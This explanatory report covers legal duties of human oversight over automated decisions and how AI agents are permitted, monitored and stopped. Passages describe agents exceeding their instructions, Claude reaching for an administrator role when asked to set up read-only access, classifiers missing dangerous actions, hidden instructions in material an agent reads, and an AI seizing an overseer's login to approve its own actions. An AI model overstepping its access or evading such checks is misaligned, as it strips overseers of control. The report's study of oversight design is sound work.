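None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days beforehand because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists separately, including credit, hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The wording of Articles 14 and 26 did not change.

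If a private bank puts a scoring system into service before 2 December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. A bank that installs one in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could stay outside Articles 14 and 26 indefinitely. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Until these dates, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main EU-wide rule on whether a person must take part in the loan decision, and it already applies to both old and new systems.

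### Britain and California define the human's part

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, which has applied since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

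That puts into statute roughly what the EU's authorities had only said in guidelines, so the four-second clerk more clearly fails to count as human involvement under British law than under EU law. But the consequences are smaller in Britain, which now generally allows significant automated decisions and keeps something like the old ban only where they rely on sensitive data. The bank may refuse the loan by computer as long as it tells the applicant about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account, so it's uncertain whether a credit agency's score would count as a decision in Britain.

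California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete test of human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The loan clerk may meet the knowledge and authority requirements, but she fails the analysis requirement because she did not open anything.

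A business covered by the rules must give notice before using the technology, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Lending is among the significant decisions the rules cover, but California's privacy statute exempts personal data subject to federal financial privacy law. This exemption covers most of the data a bank collects for a personal loan, so the rules, which contain the clearest test of the clerk's role, will seldom apply to her.

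Here is how each set of rules would probably treat the refused loan:

| Rules | The clerk confirms in four seconds | The clerk decides after studying the file | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | An automated decision, which is banned unless an exception applies | A human decision, unless the agency's score still determines the result | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A high-risk system that needs competent oversight | The same | Starts 2 December 2027 |
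| UK Act of 2025 | An automated decision, which is allowed with safeguards | A human decision | In force |
| California's rules | An automated decision, but only if the data is not exempt | Outside the rules | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |

### Do these duties protect people?

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks such duties can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and found that they rested on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The research he surveyed suggested that people mostly can't. He concluded that the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government", since an agency can adopt a poor system, point to the official who checks it and blame that official when it fails.

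Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case and could reject it. Green does not want to remove people and let the software decide alone.

Defenders of oversight usually claim less for it than the people Green criticized did. Corrêa (2025), in *Better together*, finds several arguments for it in the literature, including that it can reduce bias and error and support accountability by giving the task to identifiable people. Specialists quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* said that oversight was never meant to be a catch-all for managing risk, and that it depends on the overseer's training and authority. On this view, a clerk who catches a third of the bad refusals is worth having, provided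 the bank has also tested the software and applicants can appeal.

The AI Act is closer to the defenders' position. It makes oversight one requirement among several, alongside data quality, accuracy and risk management, and a provider that adds a clerk must still meet the others. Green's objection applies more strongly to the GDPR and California's rules, under which human involvement removes safeguards. This gives companies a reason to exaggerate the clerk's role. Wilson and colleagues describe the same incentive in a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, which would have excluded systems in which a human played a role.

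The accountability argument is weaker than it looks because the loan clerk didn't choose the software, set the four-second pace or know how the agency had calculated the score. Article 26 would help if regulators used it to question the managers who arranged her work. Regulators could start by asking the bank for the evidence Green wants, such as how many wrong refusals its clerks catch. None of the four sets of rules expressly requires a bank to measure that.

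## How are AI agents given permission to act?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a chain of actions, using tools such as a web browser, a company database or a payment system. Rules written around a single decision, such as a refused loan, are hard to apply to an agent. Suppose a company uses one to process supplier invoices. For each invoice, the agent takes about 12 steps to reach a payment, including opening the email, reading the attachment, looking up the supplier and finding the purchase order. If 40 invoices arrive in a day, the agent takes about 480 steps.

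A clerk could approve every step, but at 20 seconds each, this would take four minutes per invoice, perhaps as long as doing the work by hand. The clerk would also see each step separately. "Open supplier record" and "save payment" both look routine, and a mistake may be visible only when someone considers them together. Even if each step has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in 480 steps is 1 − 0.999⁴⁸⁰, or about 38%, and the clerk would have to spot that error among hundreds of correct steps.

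### Approval fatigue

For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. Most commands are probably harmless, so approving nearly all of them could be right. But about 62% of users have at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

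Anthropic then tested whether people read the requests. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 of the commands, six more than the check alone.

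The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so developers may take more care with their own projects. Anthropic also has a product to sell. Still, the artificial setting doesn't explain why the testers got worse as the session went on.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Some limits work without anyone monitoring the agent. An allow-list names the actions an agent may take alone, and a deny-list names those it may never take. Singapore's IMDA recommends enforcing such limits in the software around the agent rather than in its instructions. If the software withholds a tool, the agent can't use it even if it fails to follow its instructions.

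The design of an agent's tools also affects how well its actions can be checked and limited. Zhu and Cai point out that a structured request names an operation and its details, so the receiving service can check who is asking and whether the request is valid. These checks are harder when an agent does the same job by clicking around a screen. For example, a payment tool that accepts only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount can't send money to a bank account that the agent read in an email.

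An allow-list that is too broad does little to restrict an agent. Among active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026, 5% had allowed it to run every system command. Another 43% had allowed it to run any program written in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers much the same in practice.

An agent also needs credentials, such as a login, and these should give it only the access its task requires. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a person or department responsible for it. Its permissions should expire, and nobody should be able to grant an agent more access than they have themselves. An agent that borrows an employee's login can do everything the employee can, and the records may not show which of them took an action. Agents can also try to use more access than they need. When someone at Anthropic told Claude to set up read-only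 access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the automated check stopped it.

Caps on money, time or the number of actions limit the damage an agent can do, without anyone having to judge a particular action. The damage possible under a daily cap depends on how soon someone would notice a problem. If an agent may spend 100,000 euros a day and staff check the accounts every five working days, it could misspend 500,000 euros before they find out. A manager should therefore choose the cap and the time between checks together.

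### Approving the plan and the steps that nobody can undo

Approving a plan takes one decision instead of hundreds, and the reviewer can see what the steps are for. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, although some people probably rejected a plan because they had changed their minds, not because it was dangerous. A plan can also go out of date when the agent finds something unexpected, and approval of the plan shouldn't extend to whatever the agent decides to do instead.

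An organisation can approve an agent's plan and still require separate confirmation for certain steps. IMDA suggests requiring it for actions that are irreversible, high-stakes or unusual for the agent, such as choosing a delivery route twice the usual length. The request should be short and state the risk. For the riskiest actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers give a written reason whether they approve or reject. The Polish job centres required a reason only when staff disagreed with the system.

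In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, how long an approval lasts depends on the type of action. The agent may read files without approval. Permission to edit them ends with the session, while permission for a system command can last for the whole project. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language and asks for approval again if a command looks suspicious, even when the user has already approved that kind of command.

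Irreversible steps may be rare enough for a person to confirm each one. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, a task of 480 steps would need about four confirmations, though an agent that makes payments would need more. Sometimes a delay can make a step reversible. For example, if a payment leaves the bank a day after the agent schedules it, staff have that day to cancel it.

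### Letting software decide when a person is needed

The automated check in Anthropic's study is a classifier, a second model that decides which of the agent's actions may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier doesn't check file reads and searches, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. For every other action, it makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then looks more carefully at anything it flagged. It compares the action with what the user asked for and with more than 20 rules against, for example, destroying data or sending it outside the company. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something it shouldn't.

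If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over the approvals.

In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who tells an agent to "clean up" a piece of work has not necessarily agreed to let it delete anything.

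Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) agreed that the classifier was better than constant requests for approval. But he noted that it had let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the study, and he wanted more independent evidence that it resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Restricting access works well alongside the classifier because it limits the harm an agent can do when the classifier misses a dangerous action.

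### Stopping an agent mid-task

Someone should be able to stop an agent halfway through its work. To do so, that person has to notice the problem, have the authority to act and know what will happen to the unfinished work. If a clerk stops the invoice agent after it has scheduled 20 payments, the bank may still send them. A useful stop control would cancel the agent's login and hold any actions that have not yet taken effect. Zhu and Cai warn against treating the presence of a takeover button as proof of effective control.

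The reverse can also happen, when the agent needs an answer and nobody is there. IMDA's advice is to refuse the action by default.

### A delegation rule for the invoice agent

The earlier delegation rule for approving invoices dealt with a single decision. An agent that does the whole job can keep that rule's payment limits, but it needs a permission for each kind of action:

| Action | The agent's permission |
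|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders, delivery notes and supplier records | Alone |
| Enter an invoice in the accounts | Alone, because staff can reverse the entry |
| Ask a supplier for a missing document | Alone, using a standard message to the address on file |
| Pay up to 10,000 euros to an existing supplier whose bank details have not changed, if the invoice matches an order and a delivery | Alone, up to 100,000 euros a day |
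| Pay any other invoice | Only after a clerk approves the payment |
| Add a supplier, change bank details, delete a record or change its own permissions | Never |

The finance director still owns the rule, which again expires after six months. The rest of it covers how the agent works:

- **Access.** The agent has its own login, which opens only the functions it needs. The payment system enforces the spending limits.
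- **Time.** The agent works from 7 to 10 each morning. Unfinished invoices wait until the next day.
- **Review.** At 10 the accounts team receives a list of the scheduled payments, with unusual ones at the top. The money leaves at noon the next day.
- **Stopping.** Anyone on the accounts team may stop the agent. This blocks its login and holds every payment that has not left.

Suppose an invoice for 8,400 euros arrives, apparently from an existing supplier, with a new bank account and a note asking the company to update its records. The agent may pay that amount alone, but it may not approve changed bank details, so the invoice goes to a clerk. The clerk phones the supplier on the number already on file and learns that the invoice is fake. Even if the model had followed the note, the payment tool would have sent the money only to the old account.

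If five of the day's 40 invoices need a clerk for five minutes each, the reviews take 25 minutes, compared with 2 hours 40 minutes for approving every step. Whether the reviews are worth paying for depends on how many errors the clerk catches and how much those errors would have cost.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent's autonomy by the role it leaves to its user. They imagine one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, researching how generative AI has affected the American economy. Its designers can give the user any of five roles, so more capable software doesn't have to be more autonomous. The same roles could apply to the invoice agent:

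| User's role | How the work divides | With invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | A clerk processes the invoice and asks the agent to find the order |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent matches the orders while the clerk handles disputes |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | The agent asks how to treat a partial delivery |
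| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action has serious consequences | The clerk approves payments over 10,000 euros |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off | The clerk reads the log |

One person can have several of these roles in a single task. Under the delegation rule above, the clerk is an approver for large payments and an operator for changes to bank details. For small payments, the clerk is close to an observer but can cancel a payment without switching off the agent.

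Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that developers renew the certificate when the agent's tools or surroundings change. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents' risks, has adopted the five levels. A certificate would show the role the designers intended for the user, but not whether the user performs it. Feng and colleagues ask how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping", and observe that an agent that needs only simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none.

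### How users change with experience

Users of Claude Code seem to move from approving towards observing. In its February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often. They stepped in during about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops.)

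Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which people stop approving each action and start watching for trouble. That is plausible, but the most experienced users may also differ from everyone else in other ways. The approval data covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may also attempt harder tasks. Interruptions aren't necessarily safety measures either. People interrupted to add technical information or correct the agent in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The figures don't show how often users failed to stop something they should have stopped.

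The agent also stops to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be asking at the right moments.

Among the wider range of agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes misclassified actions with no human involvement as having some.

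### What current frameworks recommend

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework acknowledges that people can't continuously watch every agent at scale, and asks organisations to limit the risks beforehand, assign responsibility, add technical controls and prepare users for their role. The revision recommends tracking how often people override agents and how quickly they respond to requests, since few overrides or very fast responses may mean people are approving without thinking. Each organisation decides which figures are cause for concern.

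Microsoft has focused on how the model itself should behave. In September it published a 37-page draft code of conduct. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) explains that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. An invoice agent that followed the code would leave a blocked payment blocked, even if the bill became overdue.

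That protection depends on training the model successfully. A month later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should plan for models that may not be trustworthy. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) describes seven rules for running models inside a company, summed up as "trust the model the least". Nadella compares an advanced model to an insider, such as an employee with wide access who might make a mistake or be working for someone else. He wants an authorised person to be able to stop the model mid-task. Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'* adds that he called for tamper-proof logs, independent audits and disclosure of security failures.

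The comparison with an insider is useful because companies already limit what trusted employees can do. Many don't let the person who adds a supplier also approve payments to it, however honest that person is. The same separation would protect the company from an agent that misunderstood its instructions or that an attacker had taken over.

### How much autonomy should agents have?

Supporters of wider autonomy argue that frequent approval requests slow people down without adding much safety. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) cites an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro who said he left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated checks produce about 25% more proposed code changes than others. Among sessions its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3%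 of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated checks. Users chose their own settings in both comparisons, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

Feng and colleagues add that users can make the result worse by intervening when the material is too complex for them to follow. Anthropic opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action, and would rather judge whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in.

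By contrast, Mitchell and co-authors (2025) argue, according to Anthropic's summary of their paper, that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because the risk grows with autonomy. Once people hand over a decision, they can no longer correct it before it takes effect, and an early error in a long task can spoil everything that follows.

Autonomy is only part of the risk. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs constantly without supervision but can do very little harm because it can use only a calculator. This suggests that a fully autonomous agent might be acceptable in a sealed test environment, where its mistakes can't affect anyone outside. The example does much less to justify giving such an agent access to a company's bank account.

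The evidence from Claude Code doesn't settle the dispute, because its users can still interrupt the agent, and the classifier hands control back to them after blocking the agent repeatedly. An observer, as Feng and colleagues use the term, could only switch the agent off. Even the enthusiastic customers Anthropic chose to feature keep some decisions for themselves. The Nuro engineer checks each comment the agent writes on a colleague's code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let the agent send messages to other people without approval. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking every action by hand when the agent works on live systems.

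## How should the job of overseeing an AI system be organised?

People still have to approve a delegation rule, check the system's decisions, stop the system when it goes wrong, hear complaints and find out whether all this is working. Suppose a national benefits agency uses AI to decide 10,000 housing support claims a day. The EU's AI Act will require such an agency to assign competent overseers, but lets it choose how to divide their work.

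### Five roles

The agency needs people in five roles:

| Role | Information | Authority | Time | Training | Protection from pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoriser | Test results, known weaknesses and staffing plans | Approve, narrow or withdraw the delegation rule | Weeks before launch and before each renewal | The system's limits and benefits law | Freedom to refuse despite a launch date or savings target |
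| Reviewer | The claimant's whole file and the system's reasons | Change the decision | Minutes per claim | Benefits rules and the system's typical mistakes | No penalty for overriding the system or working carefully |
| Duty officer | Live warnings, and what a stop would do to unfinished claims | Stop the system without asking anyone | Always on call, with few other tasks | Regular drills | No blame for an honest false alarm |
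| Appeals officer | The file and the claimant's own account | Replace the decision and have similar claims reopened | As long as the case needs | Benefits law and interviewing | A different manager from the reviewer's |
| Auditor | Records of all decisions, including those nobody appealed | Demand evidence and publish findings | Weeks per audit | Statistics and how the software works | A post that the agency's managers cannot end |

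Anyone who held all five roles would have an incentive to overlook problems. An authoriser has promised that the system will work, so stopping it means admitting a mistake. A reviewer who also heard appeals would be judging their own decisions, and an auditor who had approved the delegation rule would be reluctant to find fault with it.

A small organisation can't employ a different person for each role, but some roles combine well. Reviewers often notice trouble first, so it makes sense to let them stop the system too. The reviewer and appeals officer most need to be different people, as do the authoriser and auditor. A small council could borrow an auditor from a neighbouring one.

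### How many reviewers does it take?

If the agency wants a person to approve all 10,000 claims and expects each reviewer to handle 400 in an eight-hour shift, it needs 25 reviewers, who will have 72 seconds per claim. If a real check takes four minutes, a reviewer can do only 120 a day and the agency needs 84 reviewers. Checking a random 5% of claims at that pace takes about five people. If breaks and meetings leave only six hours per shift for checking, the agency would need 112 reviewers to give every claim a four-minute check, or six to check the sample.

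No decision goes out until the 25 reviewers approve it, but they have much less control over whether it is right. They could hardly read a file in 72 seconds, though they might notice an absurd amount of money.

With 84 reviewers, the agency has a realistic chance of correcting individual decisions before they affect anyone. But it has to keep each check at four minutes. If 24 reviewers are ill and the other 60 try to clear the queue, each check shrinks to less than three minutes, so someone needs the authority to make claims wait when there are too few reviewers.

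The five people who check a sample have more control over the system as a whole than over individual decisions. If the system gets 2% of claims wrong, it makes 200 mistakes a day. Even if the reviewers recognise every mistake they see, they will find only about ten, and the other 190 will stand unless claimants appeal. But if the error rate doubles, the sample will contain about 20 mistakes, a large enough increase to notice within a day. The agency can then stop the system and reopen the affected claims.

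Random samples often miss problems that affect few people. If foster families make 100 of the day's claims, the sample will include only about five of them. The agency could deliberately check 50 of them instead, which would take one reviewer less than half a shift.

The agency could also have its 25 reviewers check only 3,000 claims a day, spending four minutes on each. These would be 500 chosen at random and 2,500 that look doubtful or where a mistake could make someone lose their home. This is probably a better use of their time than glancing at every claim, though EU law would probably treat the other 7,000 decisions as automated.

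The agency also needs staff to handle appeals. If the system refuses 3,000 claims a day and 5% of the refused claimants appeal, the agency will receive 150 appeals a day. At half an hour each, these would take ten officers. When reviewers check only a sample of decisions, most people who are wrongly refused depend on these officers, so the agency should hire them before it launches the system.

### Watching the cases and watching the system

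Even a careful reviewer can miss a fault that shows up only across many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that scores job applicants' video interviews. The software transcribes each answer before rating it, so bad sound or an unfamiliar accent can lower the score. A hiring manager may spot one garbled transcript and ignore that applicant's score. Only someone with figures for many applicants can see that people whose first language isn't English are scoring lower in general.

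Gaube and colleagues therefore propose at least three layers of oversight. Real-time overseers, such as the hiring manager, handle individual outputs. Systemic overseers, such as technicians, look for patterns and can have the system retrained or redesigned. Compliance overseers check that the system meets legal and contractual duties. In the hiring example, the technician and the compliance officer can both stop the software, while the hiring manager can only disregard it.

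The framework came out of a week-long seminar in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe the seminar's talks and working groups, which involved computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. The participants also made up plots for a dystopian television series. In one, a transport official investigates chaos on the network and finds that it was caused by a series of decisions that his AI tool made and he authorised.

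Under the framework, an organisation writes down what the overseers at each layer monitor, how they assess risks, how they decide and what they can do. It also checks whether they have the right information, can pick it out and know how to interpret it. For example, a benefits reviewer might have a claimant's complete file but miss the one line that matters on page 30. A better screen layout might help that reviewer, but more information would not.

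Small teams of the people who wrote the framework tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. Separating roles can create this risk, so each kind of problem needs one named person who must act on it. The trials were exercises on paper, so they are good evidence that the framework can expose gaps in a plan, but they do not show whether it helps overseers catch more errors.

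Gaube and colleagues allow one person to hold several roles. For example, a radiologist may use a diagnostic tool, correct its mistakes and report patterns to the technicians. This works well because all three tasks draw on the same expertise. Combining roles is riskier in the hiring example, where the manager who checks the scores is also responsible for filling jobs quickly.

### Why overseers slip back into doing the work

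People who used to do a task themselves may struggle to oversee a machine that does it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops, each with three people who had marked students' work. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing the results. They later agreed that this was unrealistic, and some said the work had left them frustrated, bored or feeling useless.

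One participant looked for answers that the AI had given too many marks, and felt bad about taking marks away. Another, checking the same system, looked for students it might have failed unfairly. This participant enjoyed the task more, having found a purpose that seemed worthwhile.

In a second session, the groups designed their ideal screen on paper. All added ways to sort or group the answers, so that overseers could concentrate on the important ones. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, and one of these also separated finding errors from fixing them. Leaving out the button suits people who check a sample, but it wouldn't work where a person has to approve every claim.

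The researchers combined these ideas with SMART, a model from organisational psychology in which good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. From this they drew up 12 points for designers to consider. A benefits agency that followed them might give reviewers varied claims, let them choose how to check them, show them what their corrections changed and encourage them to discuss odd cases with colleagues.

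Some of these aims conflict. Several participants wanted the AI to seem like a colleague they could talk to, which might make the work more pleasant but also make them trust the AI too much. The 12 participants were students and early-career researchers, and the study didn't test whether their designs help anyone find more errors. It does suggest why telling experts to "oversee" a system isn't enough, since without a clear task they will probably go back to doing the job they know.

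### Moving some of the control to an earlier stage

Soldiers also objected to constant approvals in a trial by TNO, a Dutch research organisation. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes how eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion, working with unarmed, dog-shaped robots that searched for victims. A week later, the soldiers discussed which values had mattered in the mission and how these conflicted.

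Several soldiers thought human control was important but didn't want the extra work of approving many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The researchers concluded that the next design should show where the robots are and what they are doing, while keeping messages to a minimum. Settling more decisions before the mission is one way to reduce messages. With only eight participants, the trial was a way to find problems early. It recorded how much control the soldiers felt they had, which may differ from how much they actually had.

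One of the TNO researchers later described five patterns of control with two colleagues at an Australian university (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025). Their paper, *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, draws on research into human attention and decision-making and illustrates the patterns with real and fictional systems.

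| Pattern | How people control the machine | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One person directs or supervises it as it acts | An accurate picture of the current situation |
| Distributed real-time | A team shares that work | A complete picture between them, and good communication |
| Prior | People give it precise instructions beforehand | The ability to foresee what it will meet |
| Goal-based | People set a goal and the machine chooses how to reach it | The same foresight, and an understanding of how it will pursue the goal |
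| Human-machine team | People and machine work together and consult when necessary | Well-founded trust, which takes time to build |

A crew flying a Reaper drone uses the second pattern. The pilot and the sensor operator share a control station, and a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst often support them. The Harpy, which searches for enemy radar by itself, uses the third pattern. Its search lasts at most two hours, so the person who launches it only has to predict what will happen during that time.

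Prior control fails when the prediction is wrong. Suppose someone plans a drone's route over a village to avoid the sacred buildings, and the drone comes across a funeral procession. Nobody gave it instructions for that, so it is no longer under meaningful human control in how it responds to the procession.

The paper recommends real-time control unless there is a compelling reason to use a later pattern, such as great speed, a poor radio link, a need for silence or too many machines to supervise. The later patterns need more complex technology and make it harder to establish who is responsible. The researchers thought the machines of the time could not support the fifth pattern. Better AI may have partly solved that problem, but people would still need time to learn when to trust the machine.

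The benefits agency can combine the patterns. The authoriser exercises prior control through the delegation rule, and reviewers exercise real-time control over the claims they see. If the authoriser can foresee that the system will handle a type of claim badly, excluding that type in the rule is better than hoping that reviewers will notice every such claim.

### Handing control to a person

In a handover, the system reaches its limits and a person takes control. That person has to notice the alert, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. The system needs to give enough warning for all four steps.

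The 2023 TNO chapter describes a surveillance drone that flies low by itself until its operator sees that it has found civilians. The operator must then weigh the civilians' privacy against a thorough search and decide whether the drone should climb. If the drone flies at 15 metres a second and its camera picks up people 300 metres ahead, the operator has 20 seconds to act before it reaches them. If the operator is looking after several drones and needs 40 seconds to understand the situation and respond, the drone will have flown 300 metres past the people by then.

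A louder alarm would save little of that time. The designers could slow the drone down, give it a longer-range camera or assign it an operator who watches nothing else. Someone could also decide before the flight that the drone must climb whenever it detects people, and the operator could bring it down again for a good reason. The last option gives the operator time to think because the drone acts cautiously first.

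An organisation should use unannounced drills to measure how long its own staff take to respond to an alert, since people waiting for one will respond faster than people in the middle of other work. It should also plan for several alerts at once. One operator may be able to manage ten drones that need help at different times, but a sudden storm could make all ten need help together.

The alert should state what has happened, how long the person has to respond and what the system will do if nobody answers. If there is no answer within a set time, the alert should go to a second named person. The system also needs a safe default while it waits. For an AI agent, this usually means refusing the action, as Singapore's guidance recommends. But stopping isn't always safe. Gaube and colleagues give the example of air traffic, where nobody can pause an aircraft in flight, so the system has to keep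 aircraft apart until a controller responds. A benefits system that is unsure whether someone still qualifies should keep paying them until a reviewer is free, because a wrong payment is usually easier to put right than an eviction.

### The moral crumple zone

A person who receives control too late may still get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it. The article opens with the safety driver of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

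In March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling system while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes couldn't replace the water because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct gauge of the water level, so they judged it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

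Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident much worse. But managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to cut corners when testing valves to save money, and the designers had built a control room that gave operators misleading information. The managers and designers had more control over the causes of the accident than the operators did, but received less of the blame.

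The rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability, guards against this. Sterz and colleagues similarly tie moral responsibility to a person's power, knowledge and self-control. To apply the rule, an organisation can work out in advance which errors each overseer could realistically prevent. For example, a benefits reviewer with 72 seconds per claim can fairly be held responsible for approving an obviously absurd payment, but whoever set that pace should be held responsible for errors that only a four-minute check would find.

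The organisation can then either reduce the reviewer's responsibility or increase their authority, for example by letting them take longer over a difficult claim or send it back undecided. Increasing their authority is usually better because it also prevents some errors, whereas an indemnity would protect the reviewer from blame without helping the claimant.

Overseers who ignore a clear warning are still responsible, but investigators should also ask who chose the system, designed the screen and decided how many people to employ.

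### When someone targets the overseers

Attackers have reason to deceive, bribe or threaten people who can stop or overrule an important system. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025), by Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, examines oversight as if it were a computer system under attack. An intruder with an overseer's login has the overseer's powers, and the records will attribute the intruder's actions to the overseer. An attacker could also flood the oversight software with traffic so that staff can't see what the AI is doing. The AI system might even get hold of an overseer's login and approve its own actions.

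One analysis recommends giving users, the AI system and overseers different levels of access, encrypting data and watching for intruders. Overseers should learn to recognise manipulation and bribery, and they need a secure way to report threats. An organisation should also hire people to simulate attacks. Because the analysis covers an abstract system, it lists dangers to check but doesn't show how common they are.

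Pressure can come from inside the organisation too. Ditz and colleagues place management above the overseers, with access to the oversight system and the right to instruct them. Most organisations work this way, but it offers little protection if a manager who needs to cut spending tells benefits reviewers to approve fewer claims. The auditor and the appeals officer can resist such an instruction only if that manager doesn't control their jobs.

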